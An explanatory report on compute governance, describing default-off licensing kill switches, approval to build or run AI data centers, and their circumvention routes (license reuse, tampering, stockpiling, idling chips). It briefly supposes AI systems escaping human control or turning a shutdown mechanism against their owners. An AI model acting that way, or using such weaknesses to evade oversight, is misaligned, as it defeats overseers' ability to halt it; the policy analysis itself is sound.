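# Default-off kill switches for AI training data centers, and approval to build them

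## What do "default-off" and "approval to build" mean?

A default-off kill switch lets AI hardware run only while an outside authority keeps renewing its permission. If the authority refuses or doesn't respond, the hardware stops. Approval to build is a separate proposal under which a public body would have to consent, based on AI risk, before anyone builds or expands a large AI data center.

Both ideas come from compute governance, which tries to steer AI through the computing hardware ("compute") it depends on. Advocates worry that people will misuse powerful AI systems and that some systems will escape human control. They focus on hardware because it is hard to hide or copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" in ways that a model's abilities and training data are not. The survey also finds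 that policies relying on hardware controls tend to assume the controls are technically feasible without showing it.

### What the building contains

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the largest sites, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. The central component is the accelerator, a chip specialized for AI computation, which is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Accelerators sit in servers, which sit in racks. One standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 GPUs, and its processors draw over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical non-AI rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside release the heat into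 the air. Network equipment connects the accelerators so thousands can work on one problem.

According to the International Energy Agency's guide *Energy demand from AI*, servers use around 60% of the electricity in modern data centers of all kinds, while cooling uses from about 7% at efficient large sites to over 30% at inefficient ones. The power may come from the grid, from generators on the site, or from both. Batteries and backup generators, typically diesel, keep the machines running when the main supply fails. Operators rarely use this backup, but a kill switch has to be able to stop the machines despite it.

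These buildings are used to train AI models and to serve them. In training, accelerators process huge amounts of data for weeks or months to produce the model's weights, which are a file of numbers. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer users. GPT-4 was probably trained on a cluster of 25,000 GPUs, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the later Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 newer ones. Serving one copy of a model takes far less hardware. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) points out that a single accelerator can be enough for a mid-sized model. A company with many users will still fill whole halls with hardware running copies.

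*Separating Intelligence from Inference* also calls training "irreducibly centralized", because the accelerators must exchange data at very high speed. This overstates the case, since Epoch AI considers training across several sites possible and only guesses that companies will mostly use single sites for the next couple of years.

A switch that stops a training run prevents a new model from being created, but it does nothing about existing models, whose weights may be on other machines. Outsiders also can't easily sort buildings into training sites and serving sites, since Epoch AI's definition covers places that do both. Cutting the power to a building that does both could interrupt a risky experiment and a hospital's transcription service at the same time.

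### Default-off and stop order

The dead-man's device used on many railways is an everyday example of a default-off switch. The driver must hold a pedal or button, or press it at intervals, or the train brakes automatically. The train therefore moves only while somebody keeps confirming that it should. With an emergency brake, the train keeps moving until somebody pulls the handle. If the driver collapses alone in the cab, only the dead-man's device will stop the train.

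A stop order is an instruction to shut down equipment that otherwise keeps running. People use "kill switch" for both stop orders and default-off schemes, which causes much of the confusion in this debate. The difference is clearest when a message fails to arrive, because default-off equipment then shuts down, while equipment that relies on a stop order keeps running.

| Situation | Default-off | Stop order |
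|---|---|---|
| The authority is content; messages get through | Hardware runs on renewed permission | Hardware runs; the authority need not send anything |
| The authority wants a halt; messages get through | Hardware stops when its current permission runs out | Hardware stops once the operator or device obeys |
| The authority is content; the link fails | Hardware stops needlessly when its permission runs out | Hardware keeps running |
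| The authority wants a halt; the link fails | Hardware stops when its permission runs out | Hardware keeps running |

Default-off designs are for cases where the authority wants a halt but cannot communicate with the chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip with a "deadman's switch". He argues that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown locations, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection. The chip starts with an allowance of zero when it powers on, gains more only when a valid license arrives, and halts when the allowance runs out, even if its owner blocks all communication.

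With a default-off switch, a broken cable can stop lawful work. Petrie's remedy is a longer validity period, the time a permission lasts without renewal. If that period were several days, engineers could restore contact by satellite or carry the license in on a storage device. But a long validity period also slows a deliberate halt. If a permission has four days left when the authority changes its mind, the hardware can run for four more days. A stop order can take effect at once if it arrives and is obeyed, so a regulator might reasonably want both expiring permissions and the power to issue stop orders.

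Default-off can be a rule or a device. A law could require operators to shut down when their permission lapses, and rely on them to do it. Or the equipment could shut down when permission lapses, without the operator's cooperation. A rule without a device still reverses the legal default by making it an offense to run without permission, but it stops only operators who comply or whom the authorities can reach.

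A device can fail to detect that permission has ended. In January 2003, a train driver near Waterfall, New South Wales, had a heart attack at the controls. The poorly designed dead-man's brake failed to engage, and the train derailed on a curve at high speed. Seven people died. A chip that accepted an old license a second time would have a similar defect.

### Four places for a switch

A switch can be in the model's software, in the chip, in the building's power supply or at the grid connection. In any of these places, it can be default-off or work by stop order. A circuit breaker, for instance, could open on command, or stay closed only while it keeps receiving a renewal signal.

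**Software.** AI companies already use software controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's procedure for its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A monitoring system alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and the responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The procedure therefore defaults to a pause only after an alarm, and an agent keeps running if the monitoring system misses the problem. Software can also enforce rules across a whole data center, and many cloud companies run programs of that general type. Software switches are the easiest kind to aim at one task or customer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) notes that they may also be easier to subvert than the alternatives.

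**A switch in the chip** still works after the chip is stolen or resold. Most true default-off designs put the switch there, which requires manufacturers to build it in or alter the chip's built-in software. Barnett and colleagues rate the technological readiness of hardware-enabled mechanisms in general as "low", meaning that not even functional prototypes exist. They rate software controls the same way. They rate data-center-level controls "high", meaning there is no technological hurdle, but that category includes limits on the connections between chips and monitoring from outside as well as shutdown.

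One kind of kill switch cuts the building's power. Whoever controls the breakers, batteries and generators can stop everything in the hall, whatever software it runs. This switch is blunt, and it requires control of equipment on private property.

**The grid connection.** A utility can disconnect a site from outside the fence, but that may not be enough to shut it down, because a data center can generate its own power. Epoch AI describes plans for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to start on natural gas from its own plant and connect to the grid later. Plans for one of the data centers in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, include 238 diesel generators. US air-pollution rules effectively confine diesel to short emergencies, since generators on this scale could reach the emissions limit within a few hours, but this legal limit wouldn't physically stop them from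 running longer.

### Approval to build and approval to run

Approval to build is a one-time permission to construct or expand a data center, given before work starts. Approval to run is permission to operate AI hardware, and the holder must renew it at intervals. Default-off means that the equipment stops if approval to run lapses. Having one approval does not guarantee the other.

Suppose a company wants to build a data center with 100,000 accelerators, and the law requires only approval to build. A public body reviews the plan, asks what the company will train there and how it will keep the results under control, and approves it. Construction takes about two years, which is Epoch AI's figure for Abilene. Once the data center opens, the company needs no further permission. It can switch from serving a chatbot to training a far more capable model, or rent the data center to someone else,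 without asking the public body. The public body may not even know, because outsiders often cannot tell who is using the compute in a finished data center.

Under the reverse law, the same company needs approval to run the data center but not to build it. It builds the hall with ordinary construction permits, which do not depend on AI risk. It can install the racks and get the cooling working, but the accelerators cannot run until the authority grants permission. If the authority declines to renew that permission a year later, the accelerators must stop again, but the building remains legal.

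The main difference between approval to build and approval to run is timing. Refusing approval to build stops a project that is still a plan. Refusing to renew approval to run strands an investment that can be very large (Epoch AI puts Abilene at $32 billion in construction and equipment), so the authority would probably face heavy pressure to keep renewing. But approval to run can apply to existing data centers, and it lets the authority act on something it recently learned. Approval to build can do either only when an owner wants to expand.

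A construction freeze differs from both default-off and approval to build. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to prohibit new AI data centers, and upgrades to existing ones, until Congress passes broad AI legislation. According to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), which is hostile to the bill, one condition for lifting the ban is that Americans can approve or reject such projects in their own communities. That condition is closer to approval to build, but a community could reject a project over noise or electricity bills without having any view on AI risk.

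### How chip licenses and "kill switch" bills came to share a name

The default-off idea took shape in early 2024, largely as an answer to chip smuggling. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module that could block a data-center chip unless the chip held an up-to-date "operating license", which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The most promising near-term use was export control, since a smuggled chip would stop working once its license ran out. The report added that similar hardware licenses already existed in some commercial settings. In Wired, Knight's *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (2024) pointed out that a government or an international regulator could also cut off AI training by refusing a new license.

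*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* followed in February 2024 with a similar scheme, in which an expired license would disable a chip or slow it down. It also suggested a shared "start switch", which would let a training run begin only after several parties had signed for it. The paper warns that hackers, or an AI system working against its owners, might use a remote disabling mechanism to attack the computers it was meant to control, and concludes that such mechanisms may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. HotHardware was less careful, covering both remote shutdown and the renewable license under the headline *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*.

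Later papers focused less on smuggling and more on a general brake on AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) observed that requiring a license for all use of a device would be "effectively a remote off-switch", and suggested softening this by always allowing a basic set of safe actions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed chip licensing as one part of a worldwide "Pause Button" for large training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors a global halt to frontier AI development, uses "off switch" more loosely. In MIRI's *Summary* of its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the term means all the technical, legal and institutional capacity humanity would need to shut down dangerous AI projects.

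Then the phrase reached Congress with a different meaning. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of powerful AI to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so (Reason, *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). This is a stop order, so the systems would keep running if the department didn't send one or if it never arrived.

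In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Several chip-security proposals were also unfinished. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers circulating draft language for the annual defense bill. As of early December 2026, no default-off rule for data centers appears to be in force, but the evidence is mostly American, so an obscure rule could exist elsewhere.

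## How would a chip that needs current permission work?

A chip that needs current permission stops when that permission runs out, so its owner can't keep it running by blocking a "stop" message. The owner would have to forge a new permission, which modern cryptography makes practically impossible without the authority's key. This is why Petrie makes his chips default-off, and why *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls an expiring license "the only reliable way" to build a remote off-switch.

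This argument matters only for owners who might resist. A cloud company that obeys its regulator will stop when told to, so it doesn't need a new chip. An owner who resists can still try to get around a default-off chip by reusing an old permission or tampering with the circuit that checks permissions. Most of the engineering in these designs addresses those two problems.

### From power-on to halt

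The designs rely on public-key signatures. The authority creates two matching numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. When it signs a message with the private key, anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact message, but can't use the public key to sign a different one. In Petrie's 2025 design, the manufacturer wires the public key permanently into the chip. The chip can recognize a genuine license, but it contains no secret that a thief could use to forge one.

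Petrie spreads thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each chip. Every block does some simple job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing packets of data, and does it only while it has permission. Each block goes through the same cycle independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero, so it can't do its job yet.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it out of the chip. The owner passes it on to the authority.
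3. If the authority approves, it signs that nonce with its private key. The signed message is the operating license, and it can come back over any channel.
4. The block checks that the signature is genuine and that it matches the nonce. If so, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation the block performs lowers the allowance by one.
6. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job until a new license arrives.

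In Petrie's flow chart, the license checks run separately from the chip's work, so an owner can add a new license before the old allowance runs out.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing a license. Once a block accepts a license, it generates a new number, and the old signature no longer matches. The number is 128 bits long, so an accidental repeat is very unlikely. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches any previously licensed one at about 1 in 10²⁵, assuming a million chips with a thousand blocks each, two licenses per block per day, and five years of use. Those figures multiply to 3.65 trillion licenses, but the paper gives 36 trillion, so the chance is about ten times smaller than he says.

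The allowance counts operations rather than time, so "current permission" means permission to do a certain amount of work. A chip that sits idle half the time takes twice as long to use up its allowance. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that an operator could secretly leave chips idle to save up allowance for later, and they suggest requiring usage reports. A tamper-resistant clock in the device could also limit a license, by making permission expire on a set date however much the chip had been used.

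The chip restarts with no allowance, so an operator can't save any by switching it off. Every restart requires a new license, even for an owner in good standing.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Most computer security fails if an attacker succeeds once, and Petrie's design tries to make the attacker succeed many times. An attacker could concentrate on a single licensing circuit, but this chip has thousands of licensing blocks. The attacker has to disable most of them without damaging the useful circuits beside them, and a mistake leaves a chip that computes wrong answers. The attacker also has to repeat this work on each chip, and a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips.

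The blocks are small. Published circuits can check a signature with about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI accelerator. The share of chip area could differ from this share of transistors. Petrie also warns that scattering thousands of blocks over a chip could complicate its layout.

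His figure for communication, about 10 kilobytes to send out the nonces, doesn't fit so well. Each 128-bit nonce takes up 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes, and one with 1,000 would send 16. Ten kilobytes is enough for about 600 blocks.

An ordinary network could easily handle even the larger amount. A data center with 100,000 such chips would send out 16 gigabytes for each round of licenses. The amount matters more to operators who keep their machines cut off from outside networks for security, because they would have to let data out regularly. The data would also consist of random-looking numbers, which an inspector can't easily tell from encrypted secrets. Petrie acknowledges the concern about leaks, but the larger amount of data makes it somewhat worse than his figure implies.

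He also proposes putting several kinds of block on the same chip, so that one flaw wouldn't unlock everything. Some could use signature methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Others could replace the random number with a permanent counter, which would need about 2,000 write-once bits to handle daily licenses for five years. Another type uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share a long secret, and each license has to contain the bits of it that the block requests. But the chip would then hold secrets worth stealing, and somebody would have to store the matching secrets safely for every chip.

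All of this is a design on paper. Petrie bases his estimates on other engineers' published circuits, and he doesn't report building or testing a block.

### Firmware, security blocks or a secure processor

There are three main ways to make a licensed chip. One is to embed blocks in new chips. Another, proposed earlier, is to change the firmware (the low-level code built into a device) on existing chips. The most ambitious is to put a separate secure processor next to each accelerator or group of accelerators.

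*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare licensing schemes by dividing each into a license, a meter that tracks use, and a throttle that limits the chip when the license runs out. It also borrows a scale of adversaries from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*. A minimal adversary spends little and is very afraid of being discovered, a covert one spends a lot but still wants to avoid discovery, and an open one spends heavily and doesn't care about being discovered. The report came out of a 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

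| Route | What a license can cover | Estimated time to readiness | Tampering it should withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on existing chips | The whole chip, for a number of clock cycles | Within a year, according to a 2024 estimate | Fake or outdated firmware; physical attacks remain possible but costly at scale |
| Security blocks in new chips | The whole chip, for a number of operations | Years; Petrie gives no date | A covert project with a billion-dollar budget, and ideally a state |
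| Secure processor | The whole chip, a class of work, or one particular training run | 2 to 4 years if engineers can add it to existing designs easily; 3.7 to 7.9 years if manufacturers must build it in and wait for older chips to fall behind | Covert tampering at first; open attack by a state in a mature version |

**Firmware.** *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) starts from protections that many chips already have. At startup, the chip checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware and rejects versions older than a recorded minimum. Because of these checks, if the manufacturer releases firmware that requires a license, the owner can't simply replace it with code that doesn't.

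Each license is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number, and lets the chip run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which last six to eight days on a chip running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second. The chip stores the serial number of the last license it used and accepts only licenses with higher numbers, so it doesn't need a nonce. An owner can therefore collect several licenses in advance to avoid interruptions, but could also stockpile them to use after the authority stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that before granting more licenses, regulators could demand signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old ones.

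The scheme needs memory that the owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has some, but Petrie couldn't tell how much was free, and he guesses tens or hundreds of bits. If each license used up one bit, a hundred bits spread over five years would allow one license every 18 days. A shortage of memory could therefore force the authority to issue longer licenses than it wants, which would make a halt slower. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to send a new request containing random data each time it starts.

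Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment possible within a year. He called the development estimate rough, because chip makers don't publish the details he would need. The plan also depends on those companies because only they can sign the firmware. It is the weakest of the three routes against someone with physical access to the chip. Petrie concedes this, and relies on such attacks being too expensive and unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips. That seems reasonable if the attacker is a smuggler who wants to resell hardware, but much less so if it is a government.

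**Security blocks** address this weakness by removing the single point of failure, which requires a new generation of chips. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret, non-governmental project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a state that openly attacks chips it holds as a more ambitious case. His defenses against states, such as taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes, depend on what happens in the factory as well as on the circuit.

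Neither the firmware nor the basic security blocks can distinguish between jobs, so everything on the chip stops when permission lapses. Petrie suggests that later blocks might permit only particular models or approved tasks, but he leaves that to future work.

The choice of meter and throttle could soften this a little. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could measure, including the data accelerators send each other. Metering that traffic would burden large-scale training more than it would burden a model that runs on one accelerator. The throttle could also slow the chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND proposal in which a chip with an expired license falls to 1% of its normal performance. A hall of 100,000 accelerators would then have the computing power of about 1,000, which is far too little for a leading training run but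 might keep some essential services going.

**A secure processor** could make finer distinctions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between the accelerator and everything outside it, in an enclosure that detects tampering. It can read the data and instructions that pass through, so an authority could require a license for everything the accelerator does, for training runs above some size, or for one particular run it has reviewed.

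Enforcing a size limit requires counting the computation that has gone into a model, and the work for a large model is spread over thousands of chips. The proposed solution is a chain of signed receipts. When an accelerator produces an intermediate result, its guarantee processor attaches a statement of how many operations went into it. The next processor adds its own count and passes the total along. If the next step would push the total over the limit and the run has no license, the processor blocks that step. The receipts need enough detail to avoid counting the same work twice. The developer could still show an outsider only the conclusion, for instance that a model stayed below the limit, and keep the training method private.

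Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for such a processor. Data travelling between servers already passes through it, and a data center can replace it without redesigning the accelerator. Amazon, for example, installs its own network cards in Nvidia's racks. Petrie and Aarne want a processor powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so that it can check samples of the accelerator's reported work.

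With this design, the safe actions still allowed after a license expires could include work on small clusters, or running models that the authorities have approved in advance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises the possibility that most chips used for serving would run permanently under this fallback, and only developers would apply for licenses. That is the closest any of these designs comes to stopping training while leaving services on. But the fallback protects owners only if the authority can't revoke it, and in that case the authority also can't force owners to fix a flaw in it. An approved model might also turn out to be dangerous.

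A guarantee processor can't detect the purpose of a computation, and the same computation can find a software flaw for someone who wants to fix it or someone who wants to exploit it. It also can't detect whether a developer is training several smaller models separately, each below the limit, to combine them later. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects the combined system to be weaker than one trained in a single large run, and suggests setting the limits lower to allow for this.

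The enclosure may be the hardest part to get right. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, which helps against an opponent who fears discovery. Against one who doesn't, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the attacker gets through. According to Petrie and Aarne, only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest US government rating for this kind of physical protection in 2025. These products protect small processors that handle cryptographic keys, whereas an AI accelerator gives off far more heat and needs maintenance. It also isn't publicly known how well even those four would resist an attack by a state.

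### How long the hardware would take

Petrie and Aarne outline a development project costing between $10 million and $100 million. If the result fits easily into existing hardware, they think it could be deployed in two to four years through new firmware or added components. If it doesn't, accelerator makers would have to build it into new chips. That would take one to four years for the leading designs, plus another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips without it to stop being useful for the most advanced training, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The same reasoning should apply to Petrie's security blocks, which also require new chips.

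A CNAS report similarly estimated that development would take 18 months to four years, and that wide enough deployment would then take another four years, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

These estimates count from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. If one had started in December 2026, it would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034 by Petrie and Aarne's longer range. They wanted their system ready by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030, but that date is no longer realistic for a version built into the accelerator.

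### What engineers have built so far

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, rates hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It gives the same rating to chips that measure their own computation securely enough for a regulator to trust the results. Two years earlier, Petrie had estimated that a firmware version could be ready in one year.

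Many of the parts already exist. The H100 checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and can prove its identity with keys fixed in the chip at the factory. It also has counters that record operations, data transfers and power use. But Nvidia designed these counters to help programmers find faults, and software can access them, so *Hardware-Level Governance* ranks them as the weakest basis for policing an uncooperative owner.

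Manufacturers have already sold chips that limit what their owners may do. Intel sells processors with features that stay locked until the customer buys a license, under the name Intel On Demand. Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips in 2021. Petrie thinks an operating license would probably be simpler to implement than Nvidia's restriction, because the chip wouldn't have to recognize what kind of job it was running. These examples are weaker evidence that an operating license would be secure, because a government has more to gain from unlocking a training cluster than a customer has from unlocking extra features on an Intel processor.

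Researchers have also built a prototype, linked to the secure-processor design, that takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use. These measurements provide evidence about what the chip is doing, but a licensing system would still need a way to act on that evidence. The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security have been working on signed records of how a developer trained a model. These records make it harder to lie about a training run, but a developer who doesn't want to keep them can run different software.

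The components are further along than the complete device. None of the products or prototypes described here stops a data-center accelerator when an outside authority fails to renew its permission.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check is much closer to use than an off-switch, and the two are easy to confuse because both could help against smuggling. A server in a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with its own private key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than about 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers can narrow the area, typically to a country. A chip owner can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. The check depends on the private key staying in the chip, since someone with a copy could reply from somewhere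 else.

*Hardware-Level Governance* rates software versions of this check as "near-term" and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A check of this kind only provides information, so a smuggled chip that fails it, or never answers, keeps computing until somebody finds it. The check becomes a default-off switch only if the chip is built to restrict itself whenever it can't confirm that it is in a permitted place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that whoever runs the servers would then hold a kill switch, because they could shut down a chip by not answering it. The paper suggests making the chips' requests anonymous, so that the operator wouldn't know which chip they were ignoring.

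The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, deals with tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Reports disagree on what it requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a release from the House committee on China, describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill doesn't require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown.

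The committee's text favors ZDNet Korea's account. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the relevant passages, though Rehman disclaims any legal expertise. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism has to help show whether a chip has been illegally diverted, but it can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site count. Rehman objects that inspections on a predictable schedule would give a smuggler time to move chips around.

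The chip industry has questioned whether electronic tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is the only source for this, since Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine. The reported remark was also about tracking, so it isn't evidence that Nvidia considers an operating license practical.

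In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Her anonymous sources said the text had changed very little.

If the bill passes in that form, the requirement to carry a security mechanism will apply to exported chips and to transfers within foreign countries, so an American company's data center in Texas would not be affected. Even abroad, a chip that runs indefinitely without anyone's permission could meet the requirement. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse, theft and diversion, according to Asianet Newsable, and the department could consider operating licenses in that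 study.

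## What would happen at a data center when permission ran out?

The accelerators would stop, but most of the other equipment in the building would keep running. The damage would depend on how much warning the operator had and what the accelerators were doing when they stopped. Nobody has built a licensed data center, so this section describes a hypothetical one, using timings from real clusters where available.

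The site has 100,000 accelerators in several neighboring buildings. It draws about 150 megawatts (MW), assuming the same ratio as xAI's Colossus cluster, where 200,000 chips draw 300 MW. The other assumptions are these:

- All the accelerators are training one model, and each contains Petrie's security blocks.
- Every day at noon, the authority tops up each chip's permission to three days of full-speed work.
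- The operator obeys the law.

Most of the timings come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), in which engineers at Meta describe how training behaves at this size.

### From a missed renewal to a halt

The licenses arrive as usual at noon on Monday, but none arrive at noon on Tuesday. The chips are still licensed for two more days of work, so they keep running, and the site's software (another assumption) alerts the staff. The staff can't tell whether the authority has refused or a cable has broken, so they phone to ask. They have two days to fix the link or, if the authority has refused, to wind down.

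Saving the training state takes very little of that time. The state consists of the model's current weights, the optimizer's working numbers and a record of how far the run has got through its data. Operators save it regularly anyway because hardware often fails. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. Their system writes its state to permanent storage every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so even a sudden stop would lose at most about 33 minutes of work, or about 0.03% of a 90-day run.

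A careful operator would still stop before Thursday noon. Each security block counts its own operations, so busy chips would expire sooner than idle ones. In ordinary "synchronous" training, every chip waits for all the others, so the first to expire would stall the whole run.

A chip with only some of its blocks expired might be worse than one that had stopped completely, because it could produce wrong results, as a damaged chip can, and these can get into the saved model. On a job with 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days.

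The accelerators still draw some power after they stop, and the pumps have to keep moving coolant until the hardware cools. The operator can then switch the racks off in groups. Switching a chip off also wipes its allowance, so an inspector who watched the racks go off an hour early would know that nobody could use the leftover hour.

### Inspection and restart

An authority that had refused permission would probably want to inspect the data center before granting permission again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspections that could serve as a model, though it is mainly about countries checking on each other. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none were removed. They could start immediately if governments gave them access. The imagined site has about 1,400 racks,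 assuming 72 GPUs per rack. If each rack took five minutes, ten inspectors could count all the chips in about 12 hours.

Counting the chips doesn't show what they have been used for. To check that, Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator keep a register of each chip's work, and that a verifier rerun some of it to see whether the results match. The rerun would have to take place in a data center that both sides trusted to keep the work secret, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A dispute about what a company had trained could therefore last much longer than an inspection to find missing chips, which might take days.

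When the authority agrees to a restart, the operator switches the chips on and requests new licenses. Once the licenses arrive, the training software has to restart. Salpekar and colleagues found that reassigning all the machines could take up to five minutes. Nearly 100,000 GPUs took about 200 seconds to open connections to each other, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. The first training step could take several more minutes. Even after a lot of work to speed this up, a full recovery took up to 10 minutes. Those machines already had power, so a cold site would take longer. Still, most of the stoppage would probably be spent waiting for the authority's decision.

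### How long should a license last?

The example used three-day licenses and daily renewals. More generally, if each license lasts for a time V and the authority renews it every r, where r is shorter than V, a refusal takes between V − r and V to stop the chips. It takes the full V if the authority decides to refuse just after a renewal, and V − r if it decides just before the next one, because r of the license has already passed.

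An accidental break in renewals has the same effect as a refusal, because the chips can't distinguish the two. The worst moment for the link to fail is just before a renewal, when the chips have V − r of permission left, so only a break shorter than that is sure to be harmless.

| License lasts (V) | Renewed every (r) | A refusal stops the chips after | A break is sure to be harmless up to |
|---|---|---|---|
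| 3 days | 1 day | 2 to 3 days | 2 days |
| 3 days | 1 hour | 71 to 72 hours | 71 hours |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 40 to 60 minutes | 40 minutes |

The faster a data center must stop when permission is refused, the shorter the outages it can tolerate. The longest wait for a halt is always longer than the longest outage that is sure to be harmless, and the difference is r, the time between renewals. Renewing more often narrows this gap, but the wait is still the longer of the two. An authority that wants every refusal to take effect within an hour has to accept that any outage of more than an hour will stop lawful work too.

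Frequent renewals also mean more traffic. With 10,000 security blocks on each chip, the imagined site needs a billion signatures for every round of renewals. If the authority spread them evenly over a day, it would have to produce about 12,000 a second. With renewals every 20 minutes, it would have to produce more than 800,000 a second, and the site would send out over a terabyte of random numbers a day. Putting fewer blocks on each chip would reduce both the signing rate and the traffic, but make the chips somewhat less secure.

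Petrie considers monthly licenses for the blocks that rely on a shared secret instead of cryptography, because each license uses up part of the secret. A chip that also had ordinary blocks would normally stop when their shorter licenses ran out. But if an attacker had defeated those blocks, the authority might have to wait up to a month for the other blocks' licenses to run out.

The training run doesn't need days of warning, since 40 minutes is enough to save and stop. Restarts are a bigger problem, because any chip that loses power during a repair comes back with no allowance, and a failure every 18 minutes means 80 a day. If the link is down then, the chip stays off, even though its neighbors still have two days left. The formula therefore gives how long a lost link can be tolerated only for chips that keep running. A site that lost its link for two days would gradually lose machines.

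Whether three days is too slow depends on the danger. If the authority worries about what a model will be able to do at the end of a 90-day training run, three extra days add about 3% to the training, which matters mostly if the run is nearly finished. If a model is already breaking into other people's computers, even an hour may be too long.

### Adding a stop order

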